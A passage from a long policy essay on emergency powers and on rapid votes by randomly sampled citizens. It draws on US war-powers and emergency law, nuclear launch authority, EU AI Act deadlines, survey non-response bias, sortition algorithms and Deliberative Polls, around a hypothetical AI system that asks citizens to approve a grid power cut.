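He concedes that emergency procedures may lead to more emergencies, since officials will be tempted to use them for "middling crises". An on-call panel could have the same effect. Once operators can get 1,000 citizens to share the blame within minutes, they may ask for power cuts that they would previously have found a way to avoid.

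### Deliberating in advance

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues that emergencies leave room for thought because people can do their thinking beforehand and preserve it in habits and procedures. Someone who has practised cardiopulmonary resuscitation can act without debating the method, because researchers have already worked it out and the rescuer has rehearsed it. Her other examples include Canadian communities that contract to help one another in disasters, and Switzerland's shelters for its whole population. She regards the constitutional rule that Congress declares war as a similar safeguard, because it requires a country to deliberate before killing.

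Scarry's argument weakens the usual assumption that we must choose between acting fast and deliberating. But rehearsal works only if the emergency resembles what people rehearsed, and Schmitt doubted that law in general could anticipate emergencies. The New Orleans grid operators had also rehearsed, but their ranking of lines was still too slow to use.

The Ideas Letter's *Post-Technocratic Pathways for Responding to Emergencies* (2024) applies similar reasoning to sortition. Citizens' assemblies are slow and usually cannot make binding decisions, but the essay argues that these apparent weaknesses suit them to preparing for emergencies. Before the next pandemic, they could work out what the government should do and which rights it must preserve at all costs. People who feel partly responsible for a plan may also be more willing to follow it. The essay acknowledges that the idea raises many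 questions, including why a government in trouble would keep to a plan that doesn't bind it.

### What time limits have achieved in American law

In 1973, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution to limit how long a president could keep troops in hostilities without congressional approval. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. According to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, the president then has 60 days to withdraw them unless Congress declares war, authorizes the fighting or extends the deadline. The president may take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to leave safely. Congress also gave itself the power to order a withdrawal at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto.

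The Supreme Court undermined that last power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. Many statutes had let Congress cancel an executive decision by its own vote, called a legislative veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha*, the Court held that a legislative veto changes the law, which the Constitution allows only when both chambers pass a measure and send it to the president for signature.

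The 2026 war with Iran tested what was left of the War Powers Resolution. PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported on 1 May that the president considered the hostilities "terminated", although his letter to Congress suggested that the war might be far from over. In June the Senate joined the House in directing him to withdraw, the first time in the Resolution's history that both chambers had done so (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). But the measure was a concurrent resolution and lacked the force of law (The Week, *Trump vs Congress*, 2026). By mid-July, Finucane and Bridgeman's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) accused the president of defying Congress.

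The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has been an even weaker limit. A president who declares an emergency must name the statutes he is relying on, and the declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, but after *Chadha* it changed this to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counts 16 attempts to end emergencies this way, only one of which became law. The Act also requires Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency, but the report found no public record of such a meeting between 1980 and 2005.

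In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency under the National Emergencies Act to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, sees this as a break with earlier practice. Apart from economic sanctions, presidents had used the Act only five times before, after sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the border emergency, as Manne and Weinberger recount in *Trust the Process*. Those votes would have been enough under the original Act. Trump vetoed the resolution, and neither chamber reached the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

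The United States had 51 national emergencies in force by 5 November 2026, one of them 47 years old, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver propose that declarations lapse after 10 to 14 days unless Congress passes a new law. Their proposal is close to Ackerman's first step.

Under Somin and Braver's proposal, an emergency would end if Congress did nothing, whereas the present Act lets the president keep it going. Designers of a live vote must likewise decide what happens when too few people reply. The American experience suggests that silence should count as refusal, because a power that continues by default is hard to take back. In the grid example, though, refusal by default could leave a region exposed to an attack if a thousand people were asleep. The designers could instead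 let an operator act briefly without a vote, and have the power lapse soon afterwards unless somebody approves it.

### What courts and treaties add

American courts have recently been stricter about what an emergency allows. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law used mainly for sanctions, does not authorize tariffs. Hickey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, explains that Trump had relied on two emergencies declared in 2025, over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The Court ruled on what the statute permits and did not need to decide whether either emergency was real. In December 2025 it had also refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued. Farber (2026), in *The National Security Scam*, sees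 growing scepticism among judges about claims of emergency.

These rulings protect limits that a legislature has written into law, but they come slowly. The tariff decision came about a year after the first tariffs. A court could not stop a six-hour power cut in time, although it could order compensation and tell the operator what the law permits next time.

International law sets similar conditions. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most countries have joined, lets a state suspend some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state must proclaim the emergency officially, notify the other parties, and do no more than the situation strictly requires. It may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

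A power cut in one district would rarely meet that threshold, and a government could usually order one under ordinary law. But the Covenant also lists rights that governments can't suspend even in an emergency, including the right to life and the ban on torture. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, not every dangerous decision, but it gives some legal support to protecting residents who depend on ventilators, even against a majority vote.

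### The president and the bomb

The US president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement is an extreme case of fast decision-making in a democracy. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. After officers had detected the launch and briefed the president, perhaps ten minutes or fewer would remain for the decision. The president would confirm their identity with a code, and crews could launch land-based missiles minutes later, after which nobody could recall them. A two-person rule prevents any single officer from launching a missile, but it does not apply to the president.

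The president at least has representative consent, since voters chose him or her knowing that the office includes this power. Many people still think one person's judgement is too little protection. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized it. *The President and the Bomb* (2018), by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, proposed a quicker check on first use, in which the secretary of defence would certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. That year the physicists Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright and the policy scholar Steve Fetter suggested requiring the agreement of two officials in the line of succession, such as the vice-president and the Speaker of the House.

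Critics reply that an enemy might gamble on a second official refusing or being out of reach, which would weaken deterrence. This objection has much less force against rules that apply only to first use, when the United States is not already under nuclear attack and usually has more time. Some lawyers also doubt that the Constitution lets Congress make the president's orders depend on somebody else, since he commands the armed forces. A veto for the Speaker might also conflict with the reasoning in *Chadha*, because a member of Congress would be controlling an executive act. Giving the veto to a cabinet member would avoid that problem, but the president can dismiss a secretary who says no.

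In Senate testimony in 2017, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished between the military waking the president because an attack seems to be under way and the president waking the military to ask for a strike. A second person's consent helps most when the president wakes the military, because the danger then is one person's bad judgement. When the military wakes the president, the danger is bad information, and a second person who reads the same warning may be just as mistaken.

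On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers compared the display with the raw data from satellites and radars, an independent source of evidence that they knew how to read. The data showed no attack, and they called off the alert within minutes.

The grid example is closer to the false alarm of 1979 than to a president who wants a war. The AI system wakes the citizens, and everything they know about the intrusion comes from that system. A thousand approvals would correct for one voter's recklessness but not for a corrupted sensor. If an alarm has a one-in-five chance of being false, a separate monitoring system might help more than any number of extra voters.

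### Emergency powers over AI and electricity

American law already provides for something like the grid example, though it doesn't mention AI. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the secretary of energy order protective measures without notice or a hearing once the president has identified a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack, in writing. The order expires after 15 days unless the secretary renews it, which requires the president to find that the emergency continues. As in Rome, one party declares the emergency and another acts on it, but the secretary works for the president, so the two are much less independent than the Roman Senate and the dictator were.

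AI-specific laws mostly deal with dangerous products. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company to see whether it will fix the problem itself. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers over these models. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

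National authorities in the EU can also order a company to correct or withdraw a risky AI system within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can impose provisional measures. Other member states and the Commission normally have three months to object, and if none does, the measures count as justified. Companies that learn of an AI incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure must report it within two days. In California, a law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

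All these deadlines are far too long for the grid example, because they are meant to help officials take an AI system off the market or find out what went wrong with it. The AI Act also requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it, and the high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of electricity. This requirement gives someone the means to refuse a power cut, but it doesn't settle who has the right to approve one that would affect 400,000 people.

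### Would a live vote pass the usual tests?

Emergency-powers doctrine has had much the same requirements from Rome to the AI Act. Someone other than the user of the power should declare the emergency. The law should narrowly define what the user may do, and the power should expire automatically. The action should be as reversible as possible, and an independent body should review it afterwards.

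Of the doctrine's requirements, a live vote best meets the separation of roles. The AI system requests the power cut, and people who gain nothing from the system's success decide whether to allow it. But the system still declares the emergency, chooses when to ask and supplies the facts. The separation would be more convincing if a different body set the threshold for an alarm, and if voters also received a second assessment from a monitoring system that the AI system does not control.

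A sample that can only vote yes or no cannot narrow the scope of a proposal. It cannot shrink the district, shorten the cut to two hours or attach a condition about patients, and it could approve something outrageous if the question were vague enough. In the tariff case, the Court could enforce a limit because Congress had passed a statute for it to interpret. A live vote likewise needs a written law that limits what it can approve.

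Sampling has the most to offer in applying time limits, after the power has been cut. Ackerman lets the executive act alone for a week or two because a legislature needs that long to meet and deliberate. A sample might be able to vote within an hour. An operator could therefore cut the power under preset rules, and the cut would end after an hour or two unless a sampled panel voted to extend it, perhaps by a larger majority each time. By then the engineers would know more about the intrusion, and the residents would know how the cut was affecting them. This would not work if restoring the power early let the attack resume, so the rules would need an exception for that case, with its own limit.

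A vote by sampled citizens does not make a decision more reversible. An operator can restore electricity after a shutdown but cannot revive a patient who died when a ventilator stopped. Refusing the shutdown may also cause irreversible harm if the intrusion destroys equipment that takes months to replace. Similarly, ending an emergency under the National Emergencies Act leaves in place actions already taken under it. The best protection is to choose milder measures while there is still time, and most of that choice happens before the citizens are contacted.

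Sampling citizens might even weaken later review. An inquiry can ask an operator what the screens showed and why a smaller cut would not have worked. It can hardly cross-examine a thousand people who each spent two minutes on the question, and punishing them for a wrong answer would be absurd. Captain Little was liable for damages until Congress covered them, but a grid operator with 700 approvals out of 1,000 would tell the inquiry that the citizens had decided.

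## Sampling statistics and the problem of who answers in minutes

An inquiry could learn about public opinion from 700 approvals out of 1,000 only if those 1,000 people were a fair sample of the public. Statisticians can calculate how far a random sample is likely to differ from its population, but they can say much less when people have five minutes to answer and most of them don't respond.

### Why a thousand people can stand for millions

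*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) explains sampling by comparing it to tasting soup. If the soup is well stirred, a cook can judge its flavour from a spoonful, however big the pot is. Drawing names at random from a population serves the same purpose as stirring, because it gives everyone the same chance of being selected. Every sizeable group then appears in the sample in roughly its true proportion, including groups the organisers never thought to look for.

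Samples still differ by chance. If a share *p* of the population approves of a power cut, and *n* randomly chosen people all answer, then about 95 per cent of samples will land within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

of the true figure. This is the margin of error. It is widest when opinion is evenly divided, and with *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.5 it comes to about 3.1 percentage points. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so a thousand people serve almost equally well for a district of 400,000 and for a grid with 20 million users. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

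A sample's vote gives the right result if its majority matches the public's, even if the percentage is inaccurate. If 55 per cent of the public approve, about 18 per cent of samples of 100 people will fail to show majority approval, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent of samples of 1,000. The table gives the chance of this error for three levels of public support, counting a tie as a failure.

| Public support | 100 answers | 500 answers | 1,000 answers |
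|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 46% | 34% | 27% |
| 55% | 18% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When 51 per cent of the population supports a proposal, even a random sample of 1,000 people will show a majority against it more than a quarter of the time. Errors this close to an even split are less serious because the wrong verdict disappoints 51 per cent of people, while the right one would have disappointed 49 per cent.

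### When most people don't answer

These figures assume that everyone in the sample replies. Suppose instead that the AI system in the grid example alerts 10,000 randomly chosen residents, and 1,000 of them answer within five minutes. Of those, 60 per cent approve the power cut. The other 9,000 were asleep, driving, at work or undecided, and only 45 per cent of them would have approved. True support among the 10,000 is then

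(600 + 4,050) / 10,000 = 46.5 per cent.

A majority opposed the cut, but the system reported 60 per cent approval with a margin of error of three points. The cause is non-response bias, which arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. A larger sample drawn the same way would not correct it. If the system alerted 100,000 people and 10,000 replied, 60 per cent of respondents would still approve, and only the margin of error would change, shrinking to one point.

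Meng worked out a formula for this error that holds for any sample, however people came to be in it:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × *σ*

The error is the sample's average minus the population's. *N* is the population size and *n* is the number who answered. The standard deviation, *σ*, measures how divided people are, and for a yes-or-no question it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The correlation between answering and approving, *ρ*, is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to reply.

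In the example, the square root is √(9,000 / 1,000) = 3, *σ* is about 0.499 and the error is 0.135, so *ρ* is about 0.09. Most researchers would call that a weak correlation, but it was enough to change the result from refusal to approval. By the same arithmetic, the thousand answers are about as accurate as 14 answers from a random sample in which everybody replied.

For a given correlation and number of answers, the error grows with the size of the population. A random draw keeps *ρ* to around 1/√*N*, which cancels this effect, but nothing keeps *ρ* that small when people decide for themselves whether to answer. If the system alerted all 400,000 residents and received the same thousand answers, a correlation of just 0.014 would produce the same 13.5-point error. Using a large survey from the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 between answering and supporting Donald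 Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

Pollsters can rarely measure such errors, because they don't know the true figure. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since the US government counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared that count with three surveys. One, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 answers a week. In April 2021 its estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May it overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, which the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by post from random addresses, was off by about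 four points.

The Facebook survey's organisers had not adjusted their results for education or race. The Census Bureau had adjusted for both and still missed badly.

A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits its purpose, and that Meng's correlation does not show whether a biased survey can still track trends. This is a reasonable defence of a survey meant to follow a pandemic, although the errors Bradley and colleagues found grew from month to month. It does not help a live vote, which happens once and depends on whether support is above or below a fixed threshold.

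### How fast people reply

Very few people answer telephone polls. *Telephone Polling On The Decline* (2019) reports that Pew Research Center's response rate fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2018. For a national poll in January 2026, interviewers called or texted more than 86,000 voters over six days to get 1,625 interviews, according to a methodology note reposted by a forum user called Postimo. Letters and paper questionnaires get much higher response rates but take months. Pew Research Center's *2026 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2026) gives a response rate of 30 per cent for a survey that ran from January to June.

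Many pollsters now use panels of randomly recruited people who have agreed to take surveys regularly. In August 2026, 92 per cent of the 5,602 people invited to one such survey replied within a week, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). But only 12 per cent of those first approached had answered the recruitment survey, 74 per cent of those invited to join had agreed, and 40 per cent of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives 3 per cent. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports a response rate of 29.7 per cent over five days and 7.4 per cent overall. Panels get high response rates partly because most people who would have refused did so earlier.

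Text messages are the fastest way to get responses. *Text Message Notification for Web Surveys* (McGeeney and Yan, 2016) reports a 2015 experiment in which 15 per cent of panel members who received a text and an email completed a survey within half an hour, compared with 6 per cent of those who received only an email. Both groups came from the 54 per cent of the panel who had agreed to receive texts. People aged 65 and over made up 16 per cent of those who agreed and 32 per cent of those who did not.

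Jackson and Stapleton's *Live-Text Surveys in Probability Panels* examines two polls that drew on the same panel in the same week of March 2025. In the first, which sent its questions by text one at a time, 23 per cent of the people invited had answered after six hours, and 26 per cent had answered when it closed after sixteen. In the second, which sent a link to a web survey, 13 per cent had answered after six hours.

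A small pilot study in health, *Text messaging as a community-based survey tool*, offers better evidence about how many people answer within minutes. Participants answered 72 per cent of 1,512 texted questions about medical scenarios. Half of the answers came within five minutes, and the slowest took fifteen hours. About 36 per cent of all the questions were therefore answered within five minutes, by people who had no particular duty to hurry.

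### Who replies first

People who reply quickly are not a random sample of those who eventually reply. In the web poll that Jackson and Stapleton studied, 47 per cent of those who answered in the first sixteen hours had a degree, compared with 36 per cent of American adults, and nobody answered in Spanish. The public was split almost evenly between the two main parties, but the early web respondents leaned Republican by about ten points and those who answered by text leaned Democratic by four. The result of a close vote could therefore depend on whether the organisers sent a link to a web poll or asked the question by text. In a survey of students, *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) found that racial minorities made up 23.5 per cent of early respondents, 27.4 per cent of late ones and 29.3 per cent of those who never answered.

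Pollsters correct such imbalances by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. In an invented example from *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (Auerbach, 2025), supervisors are half of a workforce but 90 per cent of those who answer a survey. If 80 per cent of supervisors and 20 per cent of other staff are dissatisfied, the raw result is 74 per cent. Weighting each group as half of the total restores the true figure of 50 per cent. This works only if the supervisors who answered think like those who didn't.

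Auerbach then examined a real survey of US federal employees from 2022, in which a third of them responded over six weeks. Just under 35 per cent of those who replied on the first day were dissatisfied with their organisation, compared with just under 27 per cent of those who replied at the end. The overall figure was 31 per cent, and weighting raised it to 34. Auerbach estimates that the true figure was about 20 per cent, because dissatisfied employees were twice as likely to reply on any given day. The estimate assumes that this ratio changed only slowly, but the same pattern appeared in 2018 and 2023. If Auerbach is right, weighting moved the result in the wrong direction because dissatisfaction itself made people answer.

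An alert about a power cut could have the same effect. The quickest replies might come from people terrified of the attack or from people furious about losing electricity. Nobody knows which group would answer first, so nobody can correct for the bias beforehand.

Election pollsters nevertheless manage fairly well with low response rates. In *All polls are models now*, Morris (2026) argues that the way pollsters adjust their data matters more than ever. He reweighted one Wisconsin primary poll and cut its error from about 24 points to 10. Polls before the November 2026 midterms put the Democrats about 9 points ahead, but the party was on course to win by about 14. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) blames most of that miss on poor guesses about who would vote, because most high-quality samples looked politically representative.

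Low response therefore doesn't ruin a poll by itself. But election pollsters have days, and they can weight their samples to match how people voted last time. A poll on emergency power cuts would have minutes, and no previous vote to weight by. Weighting also makes some people's answers count more than others', whereas all ballots in a referendum count equally. Whoever chose the weights could decide a close vote, so the designers would have to publish them before any emergency.

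### How large an on-call panel has to be

An on-call panel should reply faster than the general public, because its members expect to be asked. Briefing them would also change some of their answers, as Deliberative Polls show. Suppose the designers want 500 answers, which gives a margin of error of 4.4 points, and expect 40 per cent of members to reply in time, slightly more than in the health study. They then need

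500 / 0.4 = 1,250

people on duty at every moment. With three eight-hour shifts that makes 3,750 people a day, and if a new group takes over each week, 195,000 a year.

For a grid that serves 20 million people, this is about 1 per cent of the population each year. But only about 25 of the 1,250 people on duty would live in any one district of 400,000, and about ten of them would reply. If the law gave the affected district its own vote, every district would need its own panel, because nobody knows in advance which one will lose power. Each panel would need almost half of its district's residents every year. Monthly rotation would reduce this to 45,000 people a year, but each person would serve for much longer.

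These numbers depend heavily on the response rate. If only 15 per cent replied, as in the first half-hour of McGeeney and Yan's experiment, the designers would need 520,000 people a year. If 90 per cent replied, the designers would need about 87,000, with 556 on duty.

A higher response rate also reduces the possible non-response bias. If only 40 per cent of the people on duty reply, even unanimous approval cannot prove that most of those on duty agree. With a 90 per cent response rate, approval by 56 per cent of respondents is enough, because 0.9 × 0.56 is just over half. The designers would do better to pay a few hundred people to stay awake with a phone beside them than to enrol thousands who might not look at theirs. But fewer people would accept such a duty, so the bias could return at recruitment, as it can in Pew's panel.

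### Choosing the members

According to Scientific American, 63 per cent of the volunteers for Climate Assembly UK had the highest level of education, compared with 27 per cent of the population, and people worried about the climate were also over-represented. Organisers deal with this through stratified selection, which divides the population into groups and reserves places for each. About 80 per cent of people in the UK live in urban areas, so 88 of the assembly's 110 seats went to urban residents.

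Filling quotas for seven characteristics at once is a hard computing problem. *Sortition* (Procaccia, 2025) describes the "greedy" algorithm that many organisers used. At each step it finds the group with the most unfilled places relative to its remaining volunteers, and picks one of those volunteers at random. If it cannot fill the remaining quotas, it starts again. The panels meet the quotas, but the method can treat volunteers very unequally. The average volunteer for Climate Assembly UK had a 6.4 per cent chance of a seat, but in simulations the greedy method gave some volunteers a chance of less than 0.03 per cent.

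Bailey Flanigan, Procaccia and three colleagues published a fairer method in *Nature* in 2021. Their algorithm gives each whole panel that meets the quotas a probability of being drawn in a lottery, instead of adding one person at a time. A volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include her. One version maximises the lowest chance any volunteer has, then the second lowest, and so on. For Climate Assembly UK, this would have raised the lowest chance to 2.6 per cent with the same quotas. Organisers can also draw the panel in public, so people can see that nobody picked the members by hand.

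Choosing fairly among volunteers does not make the volunteers typical of the public. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee the right number of young women. Quotas for age and education may also miss differences in attitude. An on-call panel could add a quota for attitudes to risk if a slower, better survey had first measured those attitudes in the whole population.

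More recent work also pursues other goals. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) spreads probability as evenly as possible over all panels that meet the quotas, which also makes the outcome hard to predict. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, also try to stop volunteers from improving their chances by giving false personal details. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, deal with replacing members who drop out. A live vote leaves no time to call a replacement, so alternates would have to be on duty already.

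### Identity, coercion and leaks

Polls that let anyone sign up attract fake respondents, both bots and people who want the payment. Dimock (2026) warns in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that these fakes have become more sophisticated and harder to remove. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* explains that drawing names from a complete list of the population largely solves this problem, because fraudsters cannot sign themselves up.

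The organisers still have to know that the right person is holding the phone, but strict checks can do harm. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of screening out fake respondents and found that matching people against voter records increased the error, because it removed genuine ones. In a live vote, a citizen wrongly screened out would lose their vote with no time to appeal. It would be safer to verify members in person when they join and register one device for each.

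A member might also let an AI assistant answer for them. Some researchers have called AI models a potential "existential threat" to online surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this overstates the threat, though they accept that contamination of surveys is substantial. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies.

Coercion is harder to prevent. A polling booth protects voters because nobody can see what they choose, and so nobody can check whether they obeyed a threat or earned a bribe. Someone who votes by phone at home or at work may have a partner or a manager looking over their shoulder. Some internet elections let people change their vote later, when they are alone, but a five-minute vote leaves hardly any time for that. A panel member who is on duty for a week also has a week to sell their vote. The organisers could make selling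 votes less attractive by enrolling more members than they need and drawing the actual voters only when an alarm comes.

A leaked membership list would let an attacker focus on very few people. If 500 members vote and 275 approve, changing 25 of those approvals to refusals produces a tie. The alert also tells hundreds of strangers that the grid's defenders have noticed the intrusion, and one screenshot could warn the intruder to move faster. If silence counts as refusal, an intruder who wants the power to stay on only has to keep the question from reaching members' phones.

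## Deliberative Polls and what is lost when deliberation is shortened

Even if most members of an on-call panel reply in time and perfectly represent the public, they may have hardly thought about the issue they are voting on. James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls question the same people before and after they study and discuss an issue. These polls are the best evidence of how far considered opinions differ from first reactions, and of what voters lose when they have minutes instead of a weekend.

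### The steps and the reasons for them

The first survey comes before any briefing, so it gives a baseline for measuring changes in opinion. An advisory committee of people who disagree about the topic checks the briefing for balance and accuracy, so that every participant sees the best arguments on both sides.

The organisers assign participants to small groups at random, and the moderators stay out of the argument. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that, under their guidelines, moderators should not express opinions, add facts, take a show of hands or even correct false statements. Participants have to learn of errors in other ways, for instance when a group asks the experts a question and they answer in front of everyone.

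Participants answer the final survey in private, so nobody has to side openly with or against the group. The control group shows how opinions would have changed without the event. If a news story changes participants' opinions that week, it should change the control group's too, and the researchers can subtract that effect.

A control group does not remove every bias, because people decide for themselves whether to attend. In a 2023 poll about AI chatbots, 39 per cent of the people invited took part, while 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The people who gave up a weekend may have been unusually open to changing their minds. Gelauff and colleagues mention a solution from Norway, where researchers compared two groups that had deliberated on different topics, so that each served as the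 control for the other.

### America in One Room

The best-known Deliberative Poll took place in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 526 registered voters from across the United States came for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered the same questions from home. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruited both groups from a panel it had built by random sampling. The participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

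The researchers focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans the other, and most others in each party who had an opinion leaned towards their party's end. After the weekend, the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and the movement was statistically significant on 19 of those, according to Stanford News (2021). The table gives average scores for five of the proposals.

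| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who came illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 3.7 → 4.54 | 8.9 → 9.06 |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 3.25 → 3.15 | 6.9 → 6.09 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 2.96 | 8.1 → 7.94 |

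The largest shifts were on immigration. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and support for protecting immigrants who had arrived as children rose from 36 to 61 per cent. But Democrats became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, and the gap between the parties over the Green New Deal widened slightly, so discussion did not move everyone towards the middle.

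Some movement would have happened without deliberation. A person who answers 10 in the first survey can only stay there or come down in the second, so extreme groups tend to look more moderate when researchers measure them again. Republicans who began at 10 on refugees ended at 6.49 on average. The control group helps separate this effect from the effect of deliberation, because its extreme members faced the same limit. Fishkin and colleagues found very little change in that group.

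Fishkin's centre has a financial stake in these results, because Deliberative Polling is a registered trademark and the fees support the centre's research. But the Dallas sample was large, the control group was larger, and shifts of 25 or 30 points are hard to dismiss. Large shifts also occur on questions that seem settled. Stanford University reports that in a 2010 London poll, 89 per cent of participants at first wanted politicians and officials to disclose all their communications with lobbyists, but only 59 per cent did after deliberation. A live vote with 89 per cent approval would look decisive, but support could fall just as far if the voters deliberated.

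The Dallas weekend left little time for each proposal. Small-group and plenary sessions lasted 90 minutes each, so one of each for all five subjects comes to 15 hours. With 47 proposals to cover, small groups had under ten minutes per proposal, enough for each person in a group of 13 to speak for about 44 seconds. A live vote concerns only one proposal, which makes twelve minutes seem less inadequate. But the Dallas participants had read the briefing beforehand, could apply what they learned from one proposal to the next, and had whole evenings to think.

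### The AI polls of 2025

Deliberative Polls about AI now mostly take place by video. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held the Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents with 503 people from India and the United States. AI agents are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, for example by booking travel or moving money. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. *People Shaping AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, says that academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing and supplied some of the experts.

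The participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* notes that they were more open to agents acting independently if users had safeguards, such as giving final approval. But an agent that needs final approval is not acting independently, so this mostly shows support for human approval. The users would also be approving actions that affect their own money or health, whereas the people approving in the grid example would mostly be risking other people's.

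Neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's gives percentages for these findings, but a related survey without deliberation offers a rough idea. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a survey of more than a thousand people in several parts of the world. About eight in ten preferred AI systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that makes them slower. Respondents were thinking of payments, medical suggestions and family logistics, where a delay is usually a nuisance. They might answer differently if an attack were spreading while the system waited.

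The 2023 chatbot poll does have before-and-after figures for its 1,545 participants, who came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States, from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain, and by about four points in Brazil and Germany. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points in the United States and Spain. Participants became more favourable to AI and more aware of one of its faults, which is roughly what a balanced briefing should produce.

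In October 2025 the Stanford lab ran a second poll on AI, this time on regulation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home. The topics included consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies that build and use these systems. With only 52 people, the Colorado sample has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the poll gives little information about opinion in the state whose law was under discussion. The poll's subject is much closer to an advance mandate than to a live vote, because the participants were judging general rules rather than a pending decision.

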